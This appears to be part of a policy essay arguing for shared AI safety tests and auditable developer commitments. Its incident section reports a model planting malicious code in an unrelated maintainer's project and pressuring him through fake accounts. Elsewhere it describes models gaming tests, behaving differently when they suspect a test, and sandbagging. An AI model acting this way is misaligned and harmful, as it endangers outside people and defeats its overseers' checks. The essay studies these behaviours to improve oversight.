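| Threshold | How much error the phone may show | The score at which a model counts as dangerous |
| Consequence | Nobody may sell a phone that fails | What the developer does about a dangerous model |

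European regulators fixed all four for phones, but for the network the GSM committee fixed only the interfaces between components.

The test procedure is the closest thing in AI testing to a GSM interface. If all testers grade answers in the same way and record the same settings, a government or a customer can read anyone's results, and test makers stay free to invent better questions. The government institutes that ran the Llama pilot recommend something similar. Their network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, finished its first guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide recommends that testers always grade in the same way, but it lets them word a question differently for each model when measuring the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another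 badly.

A common AI safety test needs a common core of questions as well as a common procedure. A phone and a network that both met the GSM interface worked together, but two laboratories that follow the same procedure with different questions get scores that cannot be compared, since 40% on a hard set may reflect more ability than 70% on an easy one. Each developer could keep thresholds and consequences in its own safety framework, but then two developers with the same score might make different decisions.

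### Shared tests and guidance in late 2026

The network's exercises have become harder since the Llama pilot. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, AI systems that plan and use tools, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists nine participants in that exercise. The United States, home of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is a member of the network but is not on the list.

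The network ran these exercises to work out common practice, and the 2026 guide is the most concrete result so far. Under the guide, testers should record the model version, the company running it, how much reasoning they allowed, how many attempts they gave, whether safeguards were on, and how they graded the answers. But it leaves out the parts that matter most for a frontier safety test: agents, tests of a model's tendencies, attempts to get round safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. The network plans to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

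American standards work is at a similar stage. NIST (2026), the U.S. standards agency, has published draft practices for automated benchmarks. In an earlier outline for a formal testing standard, NIST said it did not expect to prescribe specific methods because the methods were changing too fast. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asks for an appendix on advanced general-purpose models.

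AI testers have common software in Inspect, a free program for running tests that UK AISI released in April 2024. UK AISI added dozens of ready-made tests that November. Inspect sends test questions to a model, gives it tools and can have another model grade the answers. It is the closest equivalent AI testers have to the single system simulator that the GSM operators specified. UK AISI also uses Petri, an Anthropic tool that simulates situations to see how a model behaves. No frontier developer appears to have promised to report its safety results through Inspect.

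MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, gives chatbots thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories and grades each chatbot from poor to excellent. MLCommons has used it to grade models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The benchmark measures how often a product gives harmful answers, but not what the model could do without its safeguards.

The developers have written their own guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its 2025 reports cover thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards and outside assessments, which is close to the division in the table above. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes the usual process, in which a company's own staff assess first what the model can do and then whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders may check either stage. The three leading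 developers therefore share an outline, but that isn't enough to make their scores comparable.

The procedure also includes who runs the test. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent testing (Transluce, *Governance*). It sets rules for the testers' independence but doesn't specify any tests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a tester from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. The Forum has since asked developers to embed several independent organisations, in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

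Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body could supply the common questions and thresholds that nobody has yet agreed on.

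### How the setup changes the score

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test. A standard that named the test but not the setup would have allowed either score.

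Developers look for the best setup on ARC-AGI-3 because they want high scores, but they have no such reason to do so on a test of dangerous ability. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured help with weapons, a report based on the standard setup would have understated the model's ability by about 30 points. A safety standard should therefore require testers to report both a score from the common setup and a score from a serious attempt to improve on it.

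Safety tests show similar effects. Testers usually cap the computing an agent may use, and UK AISI found that raising the cap changed how capable agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to be advancing. With a low cap, a developer could truthfully report that its model had failed a hacking task that an attacker using more computing could get it to complete.

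Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. UK AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. The network's examples include looking up a benchmark's answers online and deleting the checks that the model's work fails. It recommends switching off internet access where a test doesn't need it and scanning the transcripts for cheating. Two laboratories would also have to agree on how to scan, because the one that scanned more thoroughly would discard more of the model's successes and report a lower score.

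### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran such tests under "deliberately permissive conditions" (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026), with internet access available and some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

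The setup was partly responsible. According to Cyber Daily, UK AISI explained that it had misconfigured the tasks and left them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. The testers had also assumed they did not need to tell the models not to deceive people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for UK AISI with a simulated internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and the internet was real. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would do harm, but it kept attacking in every run even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three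 of 25 runs.

So a test made up only of questions would have given Mythos 5 a good result, which is why a standard for tendencies has to include tasks in which testers watch what the model does. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models.

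The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would attack an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
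| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

This is close to what a common safety test would produce, with rival developers' models in one table. The scores leave out a lot, though. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, and the researchers think it might have attacked more often in longer runs.

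The lowest scores are too close to rank. Mythos 5.1 attacked once in 300 runs, and Opus 5.5 never attacked in 300. If the runs were independent, a model with a true attack rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of never attacking in 300 runs. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers ran each scenario three times.

An Anthropic model, Opus 5, also simulated the environment and classified the results. The results show no sign that it favoured Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 did worst. But rival companies would probably want a say in choosing the grader, and whenever they replaced it, they would have to check the new grader against the old one.

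### Models that notice the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real work. The test will overstate the danger if the model attacks only because it thinks its surroundings are fake and nobody will be hurt, and understate the danger if the model behaves well only because it thinks the testers are checking its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both. They read the models' written reasoning and found that 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning about whether its conduct was being tested. Such reasoning was much more common in the later Claude models, which attacked far less. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from models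 that are better at recognizing a test.

This is a serious problem for a shared standard, because developers could improve their scores without making their models safer. They could do so unintentionally, since a model that gets better at understanding its situation will also get better at recognising a well-known test.

Testers could report how often each model voiced suspicion, as the network recommends, and give separate attack rates for runs with and without it. This would help, but it could miss suspicion that a model doesn't write down. More realistic tests would also help, though the July incident shows the risk of too much realism. UK AISI had given the models access to the real internet, which Anthropic says is no longer its standard practice. A simulated internet protects outsiders but is easier to recognise as fake.

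Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while insisting that the person was simulated, so a model with this belief won't necessarily behave better in real work. A standard could easily adopt this rule, but there is no equally simple rule for good behaviour, which might be sincere or might depend on the test.

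### How quickly tests age

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, one model had scored 100%, so developers could no longer use the test to distinguish that model from a stronger one.

Tests of dangerous ability are also becoming outdated. UK AISI published results from two simulated multi-step cyber-attacks in early 2026, and by about the start of May two models had completed one of its attack simulations from beginning to end. The institute also reports that the length of hacking tasks models can do on their own has been doubling every few months. If the length doubles every four months, models will manage tasks eight times as long after a year and about 4,000 times as long after four years. GSM took four years to get from freezing its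 first version to having permanent phone tests.

A test can become less useful even faster if models are trained on its questions. A model may then score well without having the ability the questions measure, so testers keep some questions secret and replace any that leak. On a test of dangerous abilities, leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is, unless the developer has trained it to refuse those questions.

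A workable standard would fix the procedure for several years and replace the questions on a schedule, perhaps every six months. At each change, testers would run the old and new questions on the same few models. If those models scored 60% on the old set and 35% on the new one, readers would know the new set was harder and could adjust their comparisons with earlier models. The GSM committee had an easier task because phones did not get better at passing its tests.

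### Comparing rival tests on the same models

Before choosing common questions, developers could compare rival tests on the same models, much as French engineers compared radio prototypes in Paris. They would have the capacity, since UK AISI's table is based on about 3,100 runs of two rival companies' models. But the engineers could measure whether a call got through, whereas nobody knows for certain how dangerous a model is, so testers can't check which test is right.

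They can get round this by having one team prepare a model that hides an ability and another team try to find it with each of the rival methods. In December 2025 UK AISI reported a trial of this kind, an "auditing game" that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A method that fails to find an ability the first team hid is unlikely to be good enough for a standard, but one that succeeds might still miss an ability that a model had learned to hide during ordinary training.

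Real incidents offer another check. UK AISI's simulated challenges ranked Mythos 5 worst, which fits what it did in July, but the researchers designed the challenges with that incident in mind. A better check would take tests that existed before an incident and see which had singled out the model responsible. Anthropic, which investigated similar incidents in its own testing, describes a broader difficulty in building tests that predict models' real-world behavior.

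Other criteria are easier to measure. Two laboratories could run the same test on the same model and see how far their scores differed. They could also measure how often models noticed they were being tested, what share of the tasks the best model still failed, and how much each test cost. Developers could then apply Temple's rule from the radio trials and adopt a common test if it was at least as good as their own on every criterion and clearly better on one. They would have to agree on the criteria before seeing results, because otherwise each would favour the criteria on which its own test did best.

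### One biology test at two laboratories

Suppose two AI developers want to know whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. They agree to ask it difficult questions about laboratory work and to grade the answers. Without further agreement, they could make all of these choices differently.

| Choice | One laboratory | The other | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person the model might help | A beginner | A trained biologist | They ask about different skills |
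| Questions | Public | Secret | The model may have seen the public ones |
| Model version | Finished product | Earlier version | The two may differ in ability |
| Safeguards | On | Off | Refusals lower the score |
| Tools | None | Web search | Search can supply missing knowledge |
| Prompts | Same for every model | Tuned to each model | Tuning usually raises the score |
| Reasoning effort | Default | Maximum | More effort usually raises the score |
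| Attempts | One | Best of several | More attempts raise the score |
| Grader | Biologists | Another AI model | One may be more lenient |
| Human comparison | Experts working from memory | Experts with internet access | The model looks better against the first group |
| Suspicion of a test | Ignored | Reported | Readers may trust a low score too much |

Two laboratories can disagree about whether a model outperforms biologists if only one of them turns off the model's safeguards. Suppose the model answers 40% of the questions correctly with its safeguards off, and biologists average 30%. With safeguards on, it refuses 60% of the questions and still gets 40% of the rest right, so it scores 16%, about half the biologists' average.

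The test would also have to specify the number of questions. The network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of them to tune the prompts and keeping the rest for the final score, so that testers don't report scores on questions they used for tuning. If the laboratories have 200 questions and keep a quarter, the final score would be based on 50. A score of 40% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is too wide to show that the model beats the biologists. Cutting the margin to three points would take about 1,000 final questions, which experts would have to write. If both laboratories used the same 50 questions, their scores would be closer together, but both could still misjudge how the model does on other questions.

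The laboratories could not publish the questions, because they might help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute favours openness about a test's aims and methods but would withhold sensitive biological and chemical material. The public part of the standard would describe the subjects, the number of questions and the grading rules, and a trusted body would hold the questions.

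To measure how much the model helps people, the laboratories would need more than a reliable score. They would have to give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare how well the groups did on a harmless task that needs similar skills. They would also have to agree on the task, the time allowed and the participants' training. Such studies are slow and expensive, so a standard might require one only when a model's score on the questions passed a certain level.

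The laboratories could not find that threshold level by testing alone. The biologists' average would be a simple choice, but a model could score below it and still greatly help a beginner. A much lower threshold would send nearly every new model to the expensive study. The developers would have to decide how much risk they would accept before knowing whose model would be the first to cross the threshold.

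## Dated safety promises AI developers have already made

AI developers have made joint safety promises since 2023, mostly without deadlines. The main exception is from May 2024, when companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Their record on that deadline is the closest available evidence of whether they would have a common test ready on time.

### Safety frameworks by the Paris summit

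Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu among them. Twenty organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks, setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable, how it would tell when a model was getting close, and what it would do then. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The companies had almost exactly 38 weeks, as long as the Europeans took to go from the Paris radio trials to signing the memorandum in Copenhagen. The companies' task was easier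 because each was writing a policy about itself and needed nobody else's agreement.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and compares developers' policies, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google published its first a few days before the Seoul summit, so the three most important signatories had already done most of what they promised. Nine of the other 17 signatories, about half, had published by March. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not.

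The date seems to have mattered. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the week or so before the Paris summit, which would be an odd coincidence if they had each chosen their own date.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, met the deadline only with a draft. The draft covered models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, and the company promised a final version within three months. It published one in August 2025, about three months late. The GSM memorandum had left room for token compliance of the same kind.

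The commitments did not set minimum contents for a framework, so each company chose its own tests and thresholds. The promise also applied only to frontier models, which the signatories defined by comparison with the most advanced existing models. A company with weaker models could therefore argue that none of them required a framework.

METR found that the twelve frameworks have many parts in common. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most describe how the company will protect a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run the model themselves. The companies therefore roughly agree on which dangers to test for, but they don't agree on the test questions, the procedure or the score that counts as dangerous.

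Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, later scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which suggests that even the highest-scoring developer could improve its framework a good deal just by borrowing from the others. The criteria are SaferAI's own and the companies never agreed to them, but the gap between 35% and 52% doesn't depend on whether the standard was too strict.

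### Promises without a date

The White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and eight more companies signed that September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups the commitments under three duties: checking that products are safe before release, securing the models, and earning the public's trust. The companies meant to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, but had no deadline for starting.

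The July commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. A small company's new model that was better than its last one but weaker than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have been exempt from the commitments under the July wording but subject to all of them under the September wording.

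The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used public disclosures to score how well each company had kept them. They scored 16 companies, including Apple, which had signed in 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here may mean that a company had poor security or that it had said nothing about its security. A company might reasonably keep quiet about how it guards its weights. But two years after the signing, anyone relying on the promise could not tell whether most of the companies had acted on it.

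Four developers made a more specific promise at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, agreeing to let the British government's testing institute examine models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the agreed access by late April 2024. Because the promise set no date for the first test, a company could say it was still working out the details. "Access" might also mean a week with the finished product or two months with a version that had no safeguards.

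### Clauses that depend on competitors

An AI company can change the promises in its safety framework without anyone else's agreement. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated attacks by insiders. Anthropic published the change, and it may have been sensible, but an operator in 1991 could not have changed the definition of a GSM network on its own a week before opening one.

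Several developers have also made their promises depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Google warned in February 2025 that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A clause OpenAI added in April 2025 lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, and then announce the adjustment.

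A decent argument for such clauses is that one more company's safeguards prevent little additional harm if a rival's model will already help anyone build a weapon. The argument is weaker for other risks, such as a company losing control of its own model, which is no safer when a rival is careless.

The GSM memorandum's entry threshold bound operators once enough of them had joined, whereas these competitor clauses let a developer loosen its commitment once a single other developer behaves badly. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with a 10% chance of releasing a badly protected model in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). One such release would let every developer with a competitor clause use it, including those that would have preferred to keep their safeguards.

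Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors were doing. Its new policy dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Dropping the promise is roughly what the prisoner's dilemma table would predict for a company that expected its competitors to keep training.

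### Calls for joint promises in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of AI developers wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI research. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

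Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The essay also called on frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The call for common standards is close to the proposal for a testing memorandum. Amodei expected some of the coordination to need legal help from governments.

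Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Amodei's commitment on evaluators, and Musk soon posted "Dario is right", according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman gave no date, saying only that he would have more to share soon. Matching one practice was also easier than coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, a possibility Altman had already raised at a staff meeting, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. He later took staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find pacing hard, and that getting every frontier developer to agree on a method would be harder still.

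The US government got AI developers to sign a safety accord before they had agreed on one themselves. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: measures to monitor a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team to check that those measures work, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements.

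The accord had no dates when it was signed. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on them on 3 December, about nine weeks later. The GSM operators had also signed first and filled in their action plan afterwards. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

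An outsider can check most of this, at least if the companies name their auditors. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The January standards are internal, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different standards, as the Seoul signatories did with their frameworks. The accord's signatories also agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Those meetings might produce a common test, but they are the part of the accord that did not get a deadline in December.

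### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision.

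Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was already under way when he announced it, so it is evidence that Anthropic was willing to slow down, but it doesn't show whether the company keeps to a date. Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to stop nine months before the delay. It did not need that promise to slow down, but its competitors cannot count on another voluntary delay.

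Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company describes this wait as experimental (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to set a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

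*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from forecasters at the AI Futures Project of what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
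| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

The six-week delay has an estimated effect of only a few days, largely because Anthropic continued its other research, so its staff could keep finding improvements to use when pretraining began. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The figures for the waits assume that developers maintain them throughout the period of rapid progress, but so far only one company has adopted the shorter wait, as an experiment. All the estimates are uncertain, but the ranking is plausible because the waits recur with each new model, unlike a single delay.

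If developers signed a memorandum promising three weeks of tests before a public release but could use the model in their own research meanwhile, the tests would slow them down by much less than three weeks. More developers might sign, but the tests would protect less against any danger that arises inside the company before release.

### How these promises compare with Copenhagen

| Promise | What each party owed | Money involved | Who loses from a breach |
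|---|---|---|---|
| GSM memorandum, 1987 | A commercial network in 1991 | Supply contracts within about a year | Suppliers and foreign operators |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A published framework by February 2025 | Staff time | Nobody directly |
| White House accord, 2026 | An auditor by 31 December and internal standards by 31 January | A contract with the auditor | Perhaps the auditor |
| Anthropic's wait, 2026 | 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Lost research time | Nobody directly |

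On paper, the Seoul promise was at least as specific as the GSM one. Anyone could check whether a company had published, and the promise set an exact date rather than just a year, so a vague deadline does not explain why eight companies missed it. The promise was weak on what companies had to deliver, since a short document and a thorough one both counted. If an operator had opened a poor GSM network in 1991, its customers would at least have complained.

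The difference in money is larger. In autumn 1988 the operators signed ten contracts for equipment that their suppliers had not finished designing. Writing a safety framework takes a few people some months, so a company that abandons it has wasted very little. The promise to hire auditors by 31 December may be the first joint promise by AI developers to lead directly to orders with outside suppliers. How much this resembles 1988 will depend on the size of the contracts, since a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor for a fortnight.

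No business depended on the Seoul promise, so people who thought a company had broken it could only complain. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety information some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians, who had no contract with Google and no investment to lose, then accused it of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The signatories had promised to be open about their testing but had not said how soon after a release, so the dispute had no clear answer. California law has required the largest developers to have a safety framework since January 2026, so that part of the promise is no longer optional for them.

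Amodei thinks employees can supply some of the missing pressure. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and writes that after a few such conversations those companies "become much more interested" in it. He is describing his own recruiting, so he has reason to overstate the effect, but the 1,171 signatures in July suggest that plenty of people in the industry do care. Skilled researchers are also one of the few things every developer has to compete for. This pressure works best on promises that job candidates can check from outside, such as a promise to publish a framework.

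## Secrecy and checking whether a developer has complied

A GSM operator could not hide a broken promise for long. If its network did not follow the standard, visitors from Germany or Sweden would get no service on phones that worked at home. Their complaints to their own operators would reveal the fault without an inspection.

An AI developer could break a promise to test its models without any customer noticing. It could run the agreed test half-heartedly, test an early version and release a later one, or use a new model internally for months before testing it.

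An inspector could be right about a developer's main product and still miss a riskier system that the public never sees, even if the developer isn't trying to hide it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by researchers from more than 20 organisations, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer runs many systems at once, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when the company relaxes a filter or gives it a new tool.

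### Published reports, outside testers and government institutes

The easiest way to check compliance is to read what a developer publishes about a new model, usually in a document called a system card. But readers see only what the developer chose to include. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards in late 2025 often left out how the tests worked, and sometimes did not name the outside testers. A reader could confirm that a developer had reported a score on the agreed test, but not that it had made a serious effort on the test or reported its worst result.

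Outside testers can ask their own questions, but most get the same access as an ordinary user, sending text to the model and reading the reply. They depend on the developer's goodwill for that access and sometimes for funding. They usually work under confidential contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they cover and what they publish. They tend to test a model once, and developers often update their models without inviting them back.

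Taxpayers pay for tests by government institutes, so the institutes don't need the developer's money, although they still need its permission. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release, and government testers have sometimes seen a model's written reasoning and the company's internal documents. UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that the developers fixed before release, which is good evidence that outside testing can make a product safer.

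Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the checking, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. The researchers would also rather not give one institution so much power over AI. Like a private tester, a government tester cannot test a model that the developer has not mentioned.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's testers reached the Claude models through the public interface, and both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards (OpenAI, 2025).

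The Claude models did well at obeying a business's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. On one test, both Claude models and o3 kept a password secret every time. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to drop its safeguards. They refused to answer difficult factual questions up to 70% of the time, which avoided some false answers but made the models less useful. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best on tests of scheming, in which a model might deceive people to pursue a goal.

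Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 was the most robust. The other three OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse, including requests about making drugs and biological weapons.

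OpenAI published results in which its rival's models beat its own, so commercial interest does not seem to have distorted the exercise badly. One of those results probably overstated how well Claude resisted attack, though, because OpenAI reused prompts its testers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, and the Claude models may have had different weaknesses. In one set of jailbreaks, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. OpenAI warns against exact comparisons for reasons like these and concludes that more standardised testing software would make such exercises easier.

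A rival has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them, which a paid tester may lack. But OpenAI and Anthropic examined only those of each other's models that anyone could already use. A memorandum that committed developers to tests before release would need somebody to check unreleased models, which developers least want competitors to see. A rival can also withdraw access, as Anthropic soon did in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's copy of the Techzine article.

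### Four levels of audit

An auditor examines the company as well as its models, reading internal records and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors see and how much they have to trust what the company tells them. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain, and the later dates they give assume that heavy investment starts soon.

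| Level | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff across the company | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
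| AAL-3 | Every model and decision, over several years | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | All of this, plus checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage to be one of the first AAL-1 audits.

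AAL-1 would probably be too weak for a testing memorandum, because its auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests, which should expose half-hearted testing. They also compare the statistical behaviour of the audited and released models, so they could tell whether the company had tested a different version.

Auditors would need AAL-3 to detect a model that a developer is using secretly. At that level, they account for how the developer uses its computing hardware. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a secret training run would leave a gap in the records. Until auditors can do this accounting reliably, a promise to test every model before internal use would rest partly on trust.

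The size of an AAL-2 sample matters too. Suppose the memorandum requires 20 tests and a developer has skimped on two of them. Auditors who rerun five tests at random have a 45% chance of picking at least one of the two (1 − 15/20 × 14/19). In the earlier example with a penalty of 1.5, cheating was worthwhile unless inspectors caught more than two-thirds of the cheats. The auditors would have to rerun nine of the 20 tests to exceed that rate, which would give them a 71% chance. These figures assume that auditors always recognise a skimped test when they rerun it.

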